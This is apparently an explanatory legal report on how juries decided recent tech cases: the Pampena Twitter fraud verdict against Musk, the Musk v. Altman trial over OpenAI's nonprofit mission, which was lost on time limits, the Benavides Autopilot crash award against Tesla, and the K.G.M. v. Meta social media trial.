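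Gonzalez Rogers was blunter than Breyer. "The reality is that people don't like him," she said of Musk, and she noted that many people don't like Altman either. Molo read insulting questionnaire answers aloud, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge seats jury in Musk-OpenAI trial after bias challenges* (2026). One prospective juror called Musk a "world-class jerk", Atkins (2026) reported in *Musk-OpenAI Jury Picked As Tech Billionaire Faces Juror Heat*. The judge denied all three of Molo's challenges for cause, and OpenAI's as well. She had told the pool to "honor their citizenship", Courthouse News Service reported, and she thought the people she questioned had done so.

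She gave more weight to what prospective jurors told her in court than to what they had written at home, though the voir dire experiments suggest that the written answers deserved more. She had less reason to worry than Breyer, however, because much of the anger at Musk was about his work for the Trump administration, which had nothing to do with OpenAI's promises, and because the jury's verdict would not bind her.

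Prospective jurors in Oakland also had views about AI. A nurse said it had added to her work because she had to check its reviews of medical records, and others feared it would destroy jobs. Some used it every day. The negative opinions could have hurt Musk as much as Altman, since Musk also owned an AI company.

### The $4.20 in blue ink

The *Pampena* jury, by then down to eight members, returned its verdict on March 20, 2026, after more than three days of deliberation. It found Musk liable for two tweets from May 2022. On May 13, he wrote that the Twitter deal was "temporarily on hold" while he waited for details about fake accounts, and on May 17 that it could not move forward until Twitter's chief executive proved that such accounts were less than 5% of the total. The jurors cleared him over a remark he had made on May 16 and rejected the claim that he had run a wider scheme to push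 down the share price.

The jurors then had to write down how much the tweets had lowered the share price on each trading day until October. For each share they sold, shareholders could claim the figure for the day of the sale. The jury wrote 97 of the 98 figures in black ink and the August 9 figure, $4.20, in blue, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk attorney flags 'bizarre' blue-ink entry in jury verdict* (2026).

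The number 420 is slang for cannabis, and Musk often jokes about it. He offered $54.20 a share for Twitter. His lawyer Alex Spiro wrote to Breyer that the figure in blue ink made the verdict "a mockery of justice". The investors' lawyers replied that the letter was "egregiously unfaithful to the record", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Takes a Swipe at Bowtied Judge in Twitter Investor Case* (2026). Breyer had already refused to declare a mistrial over the hostility that jury selection revealed. In May, Musk's lawyers asked for a new trial, arguing that the jury pool, the investors' lawyers and the blue ink together showed bias.

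Breyer rejected the argument on July 6, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Post-Trial Motions* (2026). He agreed that more of the pool disliked Musk than liked him, but Musk had been able to challenge jurors and did not name anyone on the final jury who should have been removed. The jurors seemed careful to Breyer because they had sent out six notes about the evidence and the law and caught a typing error in their instructions. They had also used blue ink elsewhere on the form, and a witness had told them about the 420 joke behind Musk's offer, which a San Francisco jury might simply have enjoyed.

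If the jurors had picked one of the 98 figures at random to write in blue, the chance of picking the $4.20 would have been about 1%, so the choice was probably deliberate. But they probably copied the number rather than inventing it, because above the damages figures they had written a reference to Exhibit 342, which showed the calculations of the investors' expert, David Tabak. At worst, they drew attention to a coincidence. That was foolish in a case about billions of dollars, but jurors can joke about a litigant and still weigh the evidence fairly. Rule 606(b) largely prevented Musk's lawyers from using the jurors' testimony to find out whether they had done so.

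The complaint about the investors' lawyers was stronger. They had asked witnesses about their ties to the area and asked Musk why he had moved out of California, which Breyer considered normal courtroom rapport. But before closing arguments, he had warned them to make sure that "it's not the negativity that dictates the verdict" and had forbidden them to ask jurors to find against Musk to send a message. One of the lawyers then did almost exactly that. Breyer ruled that the remark was improper but too brief to justify a new trial, and noted that Musk's lawyers had not objected at the time.

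Breyer did overturn the jury's finding that Musk was liable for the May 17 tweet. Tabak had testified that this tweet kept the share price down, but then said he was not offering an expert opinion on that. Musk had called no expert, so the jurors had no other expert evidence on losses, and Breyer ruled that they could not find Musk liable for the tweet without such evidence. Their mistake went against Musk, which is consistent with bias, but Tabak's confusing testimony is enough to explain it. The ruling probably won't save Musk much money, because Tabak had attributed the fall in the share price to the May 13 tweet.

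Musk appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In a brief filed on November 23, he argues that nothing connected the 9.7% drop in the share price on May 13 to anything false in his tweet, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk asks US appeals court to throw out Twitter fraud verdict* (2026). He also argues that Breyer should not have let the investors sue as a class. Reuters does not mention any argument about jury bias, which would be hard to win without naming a biased juror. One of the investors' lawyers has estimated that Musk might owe $2.6 billion plus interest if the verdict stands. The appeal was still pending in early December 2026.

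### Inferring bias from the outcomes

Breyer's main reason for trusting the *Pampena* jury was that it had rejected two of the four claims. He wrote that it "defies common sense" that jurors so prejudiced against Musk would pass up the chance to punish him. The Supreme Court had used similar reasoning about the acquittals in *Skilling*.

A split verdict is good evidence against extreme bias but almost no evidence against mild bias. Suppose that a fair jury would have found against Musk on each of the four claims with probability 42%, and that a mildly biased jury would have done so with probability 58%. That is roughly the average effect of hostile publicity in mock criminal trials. If the claims were independent, the chance of a two-two split would be

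6 × 0.42² × 0.58² ≈ 36%

for either jury, so the split could not tell them apart. A jury that found against Musk 95% of the time on every claim would split evenly only about 1% of the time. The real claims overlapped, so these figures are only illustrative. But mild bias would matter most on the closest claims, and it could easily leave a jury that accepts those and rejects the weaker ones.

Juries in the same San Francisco court reached opposite verdicts in 2023 and 2026. Both cases were about Musk's tweets, and prospective jurors in both had insulted him. In 2023, the jury cleared him even though the judge had already ruled that the tweets were false, so dislike of Musk does not decide every case. But by 2026 his political role had made him more divisive, and the evidence was different, so the two trials don't show how much dislike contributed to the second verdict.

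*Musk v. Altman* provides little evidence of whether jurors' dislike of Musk affected the verdict. The jurors decided that he had sued too late, so they never had to choose between his account of OpenAI's promises and Altman's. Dislike of Musk might have made them quicker to find that he had waited too long, but so might clear dates.

The best check on the *Pampena* jury is Breyer's own opinion of the evidence. At a hearing in June, he said it was "readily apparent to the court that Mr. Musk is liable" for two false statements, according to Law360's *Musk Fights Uphill To Toss Fraud Verdict Of Twitter Buyout*. Breyer had heard everything the jurors heard, but he had also chosen the jury, so he was partly judging his own work. Musk does not consider him neutral. After the verdict, Musk reposted a picture of Breyer in a red bow tie and said there was a 0.0% probability of a fair trial before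 a judge who dressed like that.

Researchers can't use three trials to separate the effect of jurors' dislike of Musk from the effects of the evidence, the lawyers and the judge's rulings. To do that, they would have to show a recording of one trial to many juries, some from San Francisco and some from parts of Texas where Musk is popular. If the Texan juries cleared him more often, the experiment would show that the choice of courthouse matters, but not whether the San Francisco juries were too hard on him or the Texan juries too easy.

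## Musk v. Altman: what the jury heard and decided

The nine jurors in Oakland heard how OpenAI grew from a nonprofit into one of the world's most valuable companies. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever helped found it in 2015 to develop AI safely and act as a counterweight to Google. Musk gave it $38 million. By 2017 the four were fighting over how to raise billions more, and whether Musk would control any for-profit company they set up to do it. Musk left the board in February 2018, and the others created a for-profit the next year. Microsoft later invested $13 billion. By the time of the trial OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and Musk owned a competitor, xAI.

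### The claims that reached the jury

In 2025, when Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's planned restructuring, she offered to try Musk's core claims early and put most of the others on hold. By April 2026 four claims against OpenAI and its founders were set for trial, OpenAI (2026) wrote in a court filing: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, fraud and constructive fraud. Three days before jury selection, the judge let Musk drop both fraud claims to "streamline" the case, as Fortune reported. That left two claims against OpenAI and one against Microsoft:

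- **Breach of charitable trust.** Musk said he had donated for a specific purpose, the safe development of open-source AI for everyone's benefit, and that Altman, Brockman and the nonprofit had betrayed it.
- **Unjust enrichment.** He said that the same defendants and OpenAI's for-profit company had made money from his donations that they had no right to keep.
- **Aiding and abetting.** He said that Microsoft had knowingly helped with the breach of trust.

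According to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers split the trial into liability and remedies phases on April 17, after indicating earlier that she would not, and limited the jury to an advisory role in the liability phase.

A likely reason is that Musk had just changed the remedies he wanted. Until April he had asked the OpenAI nonprofit to pay him more than $100 billion. His lawyers had argued that this was a legal remedy rather than an equitable one, which would have supported a right to a jury. On April 7 he asked for the money to go to the charity instead. He also wanted the judge to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, undo OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring and supervise its future deals. Orders like these are equitable, as is the charitable trust claim. OpenAI's lawyers called the change an "ambush" that would require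 different witnesses and evidence.

### What the judge kept from the jurors

Gonzalez Rogers, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, had set most of the limits on evidence in a March 25 pretrial order. Musk wanted four personal subjects excluded. She barred questions about one of them, ketamine, because OpenAI had no other evidence that he had used it or of how it might have affected his memory of the negotiations.

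She allowed the other three within limits. Musk's trip to the 2017 Burning Man festival could show how much attention he was paying to the talks about OpenAI's future. His relationship with Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member and the mother of four of his children, affected her credibility as a witness and her role as a go-between. His politics were relevant only if he had used political power to hurt competitors. She warned the lawyers that too much evidence on any of these topics could become unfair.

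The order restricted OpenAI too. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed its 2025 restructuring, and neither had objected. OpenAI's witnesses could say that the company had negotiated with them, but not how the talks ended, because nobody from either office would testify. OpenAI also could not tell jurors that an outside law firm had investigated the board's brief firing of Altman in 2023. This may have hurt OpenAI, because Musk's lawyers presented hours of testimony about the firing to show that Altman was dishonest.

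The decision to split the trial kept one more witness from the jury. Wazzan, Musk's damages expert, had traced as much as $134 billion of OpenAI's and Microsoft's gains to Musk's contributions, about 3,500 times what Musk had donated. For the nonprofit's part, he calculated

gain owed to Musk = value of the for-profit × nonprofit's share of it × Musk's share of the credit

Wazzan put the last figure at 50% to 75%, based on Musk's early funding and other help, the stake Musk would have received under a 2017 proposal, and his stake in xAI. In March the judge had ruled that jurors could hear this opinion, because OpenAI's complaint that Wazzan had picked convenient factors concerned how much weight it deserved. After the split, only the judge needed to hear it, which spared jurors a difficult valuation and kept a huge figure out of their deliberations about whether anyone had done wrong.

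### What Stuart Russell could say

Russell, a computer science professor at Berkeley who has studied AI for nearly fifty years, was the only AI expert Musk called. He offered four opinions:

1. AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
2. Without more work on understanding and controlling it, AI poses substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider harm to society.
3. Companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across the board, despite the risks.
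4. If nobody deals with the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic.

OpenAI tried to exclude all four of Russell's opinions, partly because he had not studied the company's safety practices. Judge Gonzalez Rogers replied that the opinions could still help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. OpenAI also argued that the third opinion was based on Russell's word and an anonymous news article, but she thought his long experience and the evidence of enormous private investment supported it well enough.

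The judge excluded Russell's fourth opinion, which cited estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Musk's lawyers conceded that Russell did not adopt the estimates as his own, and an expert may not simply pass on what other people have said. She also thought the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the estimates' value as evidence. At trial she did not allow the word "extinction", according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*.

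There are good reasons for the limit. Jurors had to decide whether Musk's gifts came with conditions and whether OpenAI broke them, and they could do that without knowing how likely AI is to kill everyone. Fear of AI might have made jurors want to punish either side, since Musk was also building AGI for profit. OpenAI would have needed its own expert to answer Russell, and the trial could have turned into a debate that no verdict would settle. Gonzalez Rogers said that a federal court might one day try a case about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial", according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

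On the other side, Musk said he had given money specifically for safe AI. If the founders chose a nonprofit because they feared a catastrophe, the size of the danger helps explain why he would have attached conditions to a gift. The judge's reasons were also narrower than her ruling, since they mostly concerned probabilities Russell had borrowed from others. She could have excluded the numbers and still let him say that the risks might be catastrophic.

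But to understand why Musk donated, jurors needed to know what the founders believed in 2015, not whether a scientist agreed with them in 2026. The founders' old emails were better evidence of that than Russell was. So the exclusion probably did little harm to Musk's case, and it had no obvious connection to the question he lost on.

The judge's refusal to let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about safety is harder to defend. Both sides kept accusing each other of neglecting it. In the Arizona trials, most juries discussed insurance despite a similar silence about it.

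### Turning corporate structure into stories

OpenAI's structure was hard to follow. A nonprofit controlled a for-profit company, which at first capped investors' returns, then removed the cap and later reorganized. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, simplified this by comparing it to a museum and its gift shop. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), he said the nonprofit owned only about a quarter of the for-profit, as if the shop had taken over the museum and sold the Picassos. His refrain was "You can't steal a charity." Musk told the jurors that the other side would make the case sound complicated, but that it was very simple.

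Molo had documents to support the story. In 2015 Altman asked Musk for $30 million over five years, and Musk replied that they should discuss governance because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman described a "pure play" nonprofit focused on safety. In a private journal from OpenAI's early years, Brockman wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. Brockman revealed on the stand that his share of OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

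OpenAI's lawyers, led by William Savitt, portrayed Musk as a jealous competitor who had wanted control, left when his co-founders refused, and sued only after they had succeeded without him and he had started xAI. Altman testified that they had founded OpenAI partly because no single person should control AGI. The company also argued that nobody had stolen anything, because the nonprofit's stake in the for-profit was worth about $200 billion, making it one of the richest nonprofits in the world.

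The museum story made the structure easy to picture, but it took the hardest point for granted. A museum's paintings clearly belong to the museum, whereas the parties disagreed about whether Musk's money had come with any conditions and whether the charity was worse off. Gonzalez Rogers gave the jurors a less vivid but more useful example in her instructions, quoted in Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*. A gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease creates a charitable trust, and a gift to the hospital generally does not. A juror using that example would look for evidence of what Musk had specified when he gave the money.

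### Eight questions, two answers

The jurors received 17 pages of instructions and a verdict form with eight questions. On the form, they had to decide whether each claim against OpenAI was too late before they could consider whether it was true. Under statutes of limitations, which set deadlines for suing, a late claim fails even if the defendant did everything the plaintiff alleges. These laws exist because memories fade, documents disappear and people need to be able to rely on old arrangements.

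| Claim | Musk sued on | Time limit | Cut-off | Jury's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | August 5, 2024 | 3 years | August 5, 2021 | Too late |
| Unjust enrichment | August 5, 2024 | 2 years | August 5, 2022 | Too late |
| Aiding and abetting (Microsoft) | November 14, 2024 | 3 years | November 14, 2021 | Not reached |

These dates come from Local News Matters' account of the instructions. MLex's summary of the verdict form gives August 2021 as the cut-off for both claims against OpenAI. The discrepancy matters only if the jurors thought Musk first had reason to sue between August 2021 and August 2022. If he had reason to sue earlier, both claims were late under either version.

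The time limit could start running later than the date of the alleged harm. *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* (Subburam, 2026), a blog post from a legal AI company, describes a two-step test. OpenAI first had to show that the alleged harm happened before the cut-off. Musk could still defeat the defense if, by then, he didn't know of the harm or of anything that would have made a reasonable person suspect it.

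The defence could point to several events to argue that Musk should have spotted any wrongdoing years earlier. Musk stopped his quarterly $5 million donations in 2017. In 2019 he received a term sheet for a for-profit arm with capped returns, and he knew that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in it. In September 2020, almost a year before the first cut-off, he tweeted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, returned to that tweet repeatedly. The argument was awkward for the defendants because they also said they had done nothing wrong.

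Musk answered that a company with capped profits could still serve a charity, and that Altman had reassured him after the 2020 tweet that OpenAI was keeping to its mission. He said he realized what had happened only when Microsoft made its $10 billion investment, announced in early 2023, and OpenAI dropped the cap. Molo called that deal a "horse of a different color". The jurors could have agreed that the deal was much worse than the earlier ones and still concluded that Musk had good reason to investigate by 2020.

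The jurors answered "yes, too late" to Questions 1 and 3. The form's instructions then required them to skip all the other questions, according to Chakraborty in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*. Those questions covered breach of trust, unjust enrichment, Microsoft's role, and two more defences, laches (an unreasonable delay that harmed the defendants) and unclean hands (misconduct by Musk connected to his own claims). The claim that Microsoft had aided a breach of trust failed because there was no valid claim for the breach itself.

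### Why the case needed a trial at all

OpenAI had twice asked Gonzalez Rogers to end the suit as filed too late, first in a motion to dismiss and then at summary judgment. She refused both times because Musk's version of events put his claims inside the time limit. At a hearing in January 2026, she said a jury would also have to decide the main dispute, which was whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not become a for-profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026).

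The quick verdict does not prove that the judge should have ended the case earlier. After watching both men testify, jurors could better judge whether Musk was telling the truth when he said he had believed Altman's reassurances.

Gonzalez Rogers could, however, have held a short trial on timing first. The jurors might then have finished after a week, and the public would have heard much less about OpenAI. But the short trial would have needed much of the same evidence, because deciding when Musk should have noticed a breach requires looking at what OpenAI promised and did. Gonzalez Rogers thought the full trial had been worthwhile. WIRED's *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI* reports that she told the lawyers afterwards that the issue was important and that a trial would "bring clarity".

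### What the verdict says about the jurors

After 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses, the jurors began deliberating on the morning of Monday, May 18. While they deliberated, Judge Gonzalez Rogers started on remedies. Wazzan had been testifying for about an hour when the judge's clerk interrupted to say the jury was done. The jurors had reached a unanimous finding in less than two hours. Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted it and dismissed the claims.

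The jurors, six women and three men, included a nursing assistant, a retiree and a city government worker. WIRED reported that they took many notes and suggested several questions, which the judge told the lawyers to work into their examinations. None of the nine appears to have explained the verdict publicly, so it is hard to know how they reached it.

The jury took two hours, which may have been enough because it answered only two questions, and both depended largely on the same few events. But the order of the questions on the verdict form also made "too late" the fastest way to finish. After three weeks in court, a tired juror with doubts about the dates might have preferred that answer to six more questions about trusts and enrichment. Several jurors had also said during selection that they disliked Musk.

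The judge's agreement offers limited reassurance. Michigan Public (2026) reported that she had said in advance she would accept the verdict, and she explained her agreement by saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it. We can't tell from this whether she would have reached the same conclusion on her own, which is what Kalven and Zeisel asked their judges.

Reporters at Local News Matters gave several chatbots the jury instructions, the verdict form and more than 30 articles they had written, and asked them to predict or fill in the answers. Perplexity and Musk's own Grok found that the claims against OpenAI were brought too late, while Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT found them timely. The reporters warned against reading much into this because the chatbots had worked from news stories rather than sworn testimony. Still, the split suggests that the timing question was closer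 than a two-hour deliberation might imply.

The trial barely tested whether jurors can handle technical evidence. To decide when Musk should have become suspicious, jurors had to read emails, a term sheet and a tweet, and judge whether he was believable. The most technical idea they needed was a cap on investors' profits. Five experts testified, but the three opinions Russell was allowed to give were general ones that most newspaper readers would already have come across.

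Even if the jurors had decided all eight questions, they would have needed little technical knowledge, because the disputes were about gifts, promises and money. They would have needed to understand how AI systems work if, for example, Musk had claimed that OpenAI released a particular model without adequate safety testing. Gonzalez Rogers kept arguments like that out of the case.

### A substantive finding or a technicality

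The two sides disagreed about whether the verdict rested on a technicality. "It's not a technical decision, it's a substantive one," Savitt told reporters. In his view, the jury had found that Musk saved up his claims to use as a weapon against a competitor he could not beat. Musk wrote that he had lost on a "calendar technicality". He called Gonzalez Rogers an activist who "simply used the jury as a fig leaf", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and said she had given people a license to loot charities as long as they kept it quiet for a few years.

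Savitt was right that the jurors decided a real factual dispute. A good part of the testimony concerned what Musk knew and when, and the answer depended on whether the jurors believed him. But they did not say why he had waited to sue. They never reached the question about unclean hands, which might have revealed their view of his motives.

Musk was right that nobody decided whether Altman and Brockman had "stolen" a charity. But his warning about secret looting was wrong, because the time limit would not have started to run if the defendants had hidden what they were doing and nothing had given Musk reason to suspect it. He lost because the jurors thought he had known enough for the time limit to start.

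The "fig leaf" charge is also weak. If Gonzalez Rogers had wanted to end the case on timing, she could have tried to do so at summary judgment, but she refused to. She did shape the verdict by writing the instructions and putting the time limits first, and the jury made her decision more legitimate. But she had told both sides before the trial what the jury's role would be, and they had agreed to it.

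Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Some of his other claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending, so Molo planned to ask the judge to let the appeal go ahead without waiting for them. Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested the appeal would be difficult because the timing question was factual. She also told the parties that she would write a brief ruling on the dismissal. The appeals court would review her findings, not the jurors' answers, so a very short ruling might give Musk's lawyers something to challenge.

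Few of the judge's decisions about evidence concerned timing. In one that did, she excluded social media posts from May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he had left. Musk wanted to use them to show that he had no reason to discover OpenAI's transformation earlier. She pointed out that Musk had already said he reached that conclusion, and hired lawyers to investigate, in 2023. The exclusion looks like a poor basis for an appeal, because posts from 2024 could hardly show what Musk knew before August 2021.

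If Musk won on appeal, there would be no jury answers on the merits. Gonzalez Rogers could have asked the jurors to complete the whole form even if they found that the claims were filed too late. Their extra answers would not have bound her, but they would have shown how the nine jurors judged the main accusation. OpenAI would have had good reason to object, since it might have won the case and still faced a public finding that it had betrayed a charity. After a reversal, the judge might be able to decide the remaining questions herself from the evidence she has already heard, without a new jury.

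## Trials over injuries from driver assistance, social media and chatbots

In *Musk v. Altman*, the judge stopped the lawyers from arguing about whether OpenAI's products were safe, but jurors in injury suits have to decide that kind of question. Recent juries have done so in cases about a Tesla that crashed while its driver was looking for his phone and about the effect of Instagram and YouTube on a young user. Dozens of families are now suing over deaths and breakdowns they blame on chatbots, but as of early December 2026 no jury appears to have decided one of their cases.

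### What jurors decide in an injury case

An injured person can argue that the company was negligent, that its product had a design defect, or both. A careful company can defeat a negligence claim and still have a defective design. After losing a trial in Miami, Tesla (2025) filed a motion that set out Florida's two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors can apply the first test largely from experience, though their expectations of a new technology may come from advertising. They usually need engineers to help them apply the second.

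The plaintiff must also prove causation, which has two parts. General causation means that the product can cause this kind of injury, and specific causation means that it injured this person. Studies of large groups help more with the first. Suppose that users of a product suffer an injury at *R* times the rate of similar people who don't use it, and that the product explains the whole difference. Then the share of users' injuries that would not have happened without the product is

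(*R* − 1) ÷ *R*

If a product doubles the risk of an injury, it causes half of the injuries among its users. If it raises the risk by 50%, it causes only a third, so it could injure thousands of people without being the likely cause of any particular plaintiff's injury. The plaintiff would then need evidence about their own history. Courts in California and many other states ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which allows for several causes at once.

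Jurors who find liability set the compensation and usually divide the fault by percentage among everyone responsible. They may also award punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. These require worse conduct and stronger proof than compensation does. In Florida, for example, the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

### What the Miami jury learned about Autopilot

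Autopilot steers a Tesla and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road. One evening in April 2019, George McGee was using it on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His Model S ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he suffered a brain injury. McGee settled with the plaintiffs, so Tesla was the only defendant when *Benavides v. Tesla* went to trial in July 2025.

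The plaintiffs' main experts, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, criticized three features of the car:

- Drivers could turn Autopilot on anywhere, including on roads that Tesla had not designed it for.
- The car checked for hands on the steering wheel but had no camera to check whether the driver was looking ahead.
- The automatic brakes did not respond to objects outside the car's lane.

Some of this was easy to follow, because jurors don't need to understand how a car recognizes objects to judge whether a safeguard that a driver can reset in seconds is good enough. A driver who ignored enough warnings got a "strikeout", which turned Autopilot off, but he could get it back by shifting into park and then back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face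 Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. One expert thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called that opinion speculation, but Judge Beth Bloom let the jury hear it.

Tesla had a serious defense, since McGee admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been watching the road. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Tesla argued that no car sold in 2019 had all the features the experts wanted, and that tests of that year's most advanced cars showed none could have avoided a crash at his speed. Moore volunteered on the stand that he drove a Model S and considered it the best car he had ever had. Tesla also warned that carmakers will hesitate to add safety features if they have to pay when reckless drivers misuse them.

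McGee's testimony helped the plaintiffs. "I trusted the technology too much," he said, according to Michigan Public's *A jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* (2025). He had expected the car to warn him and brake if it detected something ahead.

Jurors also heard a dispute that was more about Tesla's honesty than its engineering. The car had recorded a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras detected before the crash, including Benavides Leon, according to The Spokesman-Review. Tesla repeatedly denied having this data until a forensic expert for the plaintiffs recovered it. The company called its denials an honest mistake. Before the trial, Bloom rejected the accusation that Tesla had hidden or destroyed the data in bad faith, but she allowed evidence about how the company had handled it. The plaintiffs' lawyers told jurors that this handling showed "consciousness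 of guilt".

What the cameras recorded was plainly relevant because it bore on whether the car could have warned McGee. But Tesla's handling of the file years later is very weak evidence about whether the 2019 design was safe. Tesla's complaint about that evidence is therefore one of its better arguments, particularly because Cummings told reporters she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages over a cover-up.

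Bloom's rulings on Elon Musk's public statements limited both which statements jurors heard and how they could use them. She excluded his predictions about fully self-driving cars but admitted his statements about Autopilot in general, because they could help show what an ordinary buyer expected. At the end of the evidence, she ruled that his statements could not support punitive damages, since McGee had never heard them. Jurors could therefore consider the statements when deciding what a buyer would expect, but had to ignore them when deciding on punitive damages. Tesla complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers blurred this distinction in their closing argument.

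### From $129 million to $243 million

On August 1, 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. That fits the experiments in which people blamed drivers more than their cars. The jurors valued the losses of Benavides Leon's family at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, for a total of $129 million. Tesla had to pay only its own share:

- Benavides Leon's family: 0.33 × $59 million = $19.47 million
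- Angulo: 0.33 × $70 million = $23.10 million
- Tesla's compensatory damages: $42.57 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to $242.57 million. CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla* gives the same figures. The jury had found McGee twice as much to blame as Tesla, but punitive damages made up more than four fifths of what Tesla owed.

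Tesla argues that Florida law allows no punitive damages here, or at most three times the compensation that Tesla itself owes. It also argues that the Constitution caps them at the amount of that compensation. The plaintiffs reply that the two sides agreed before trial on a limit based on the full $129 million, which would leave the award unchanged.

| Punitive damages | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive amount | Total |
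|---|---|---|---|
| As the jury awarded | $42.6 million | $200.0 million | $242.6 million |
| Three times Tesla's compensation | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Equal to Tesla's compensation | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| None | $42.6 million | $0 | $42.6 million |

Tesla also wants the court to reduce the $129 million because the jury gave Angulo more than the $54 million his lawyers had requested.

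Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) urged that court to reject any duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also asked for a reversal or at least a smaller punitive award, according to Electrek. The appeal appears to be undecided.

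The punitive award looks more vulnerable on appeal than the finding of liability, because appeals courts defer to the jury on liability. In 2025 a Florida state appeals court refused to allow punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, and Tesla says the evidence in the two cases was nearly identical.

*Benavides* may not predict other Autopilot verdicts. Tesla won the first trial over an Autopilot death, in Riverside, California (Fortune, 2023). The driver in that case had been drinking. Most fatal Autopilot crashes killed the driver, whereas Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that in most states a driver with 67% of the fault would have collected nothing.

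Tesla also settles many of its riskier cases. In September 2026 it settled a suit over a Model S that hit a fire truck near San Francisco, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and let a fraudulent misrepresentation claim go forward, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report. Because cases like this one settle, two verdicts can't show how a typical jury would judge Autopilot.

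### The social media trial in Los Angeles

The plaintiff in the social media case *K.G.M. v. Meta*, known at trial by her initials or as Kaley, started using YouTube at six and later used Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat. At 17, she sued the companies behind these apps, claiming that features such as infinite scrolling, automatic video play and algorithmic recommendations had made her use the apps compulsively and damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, which went ahead in early 2026 against Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube. It was the first of three bellwether trials chosen from the suits of about 1,600 plaintiffs in California.

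Kaley's lawyers blamed the apps' design because Section 230 protects online companies from many claims over what their users post. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had rejected the plaintiffs' strict product liability claims in 2023 but let them sue for negligence. Kuhl told the jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the content of the posts and videos Kaley had seen. They had to decide whether she would have been better off seeing the same material in an app with fewer features to keep her watching.

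Critics think nobody can separate the harm caused by a platform's design from the harm caused by its content. Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, proposed a thought experiment in which Instagram keeps all its features but every post is a video of paint drying. He argued that nobody would get hooked, so the content must cause the harm. The example shows that the harm depends on content, but it may depend on design too. A child might spend much less time on a feed of entertaining videos that stopped after twenty minutes than on one that never ended. A better objection is that jurors had no way to measure how much of the harm came from each.

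The experts disagreed about whether "addiction" was the right word. Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist who testified for Kaley, compared social media to a drug. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said people could have "problematic use" without a clinical addiction. The main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses lists gambling disorder but not social media addiction. In 2023 the National Academies reviewed the research and found that it did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Social media could still seriously harm some adolescents, but the finding makes general causation harder to prove.

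Kuhl let the jury hear most of the plaintiffs' evidence on causation, so jurors had to choose between experts who read the research differently. In November 2025 she also refused to end the case at summary judgment. Meta blamed Kaley's problems on turmoil at home and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it was closer to television than to social media. Kaley had to prove only that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, not that the apps were the only or main cause.

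On March 25, 2026, after about nine days of deliberation, the jury found both companies negligent. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to Google, so Meta owed $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million. Two of the twelve jurors sided with the companies, which in federal court would normally have meant a hung jury.

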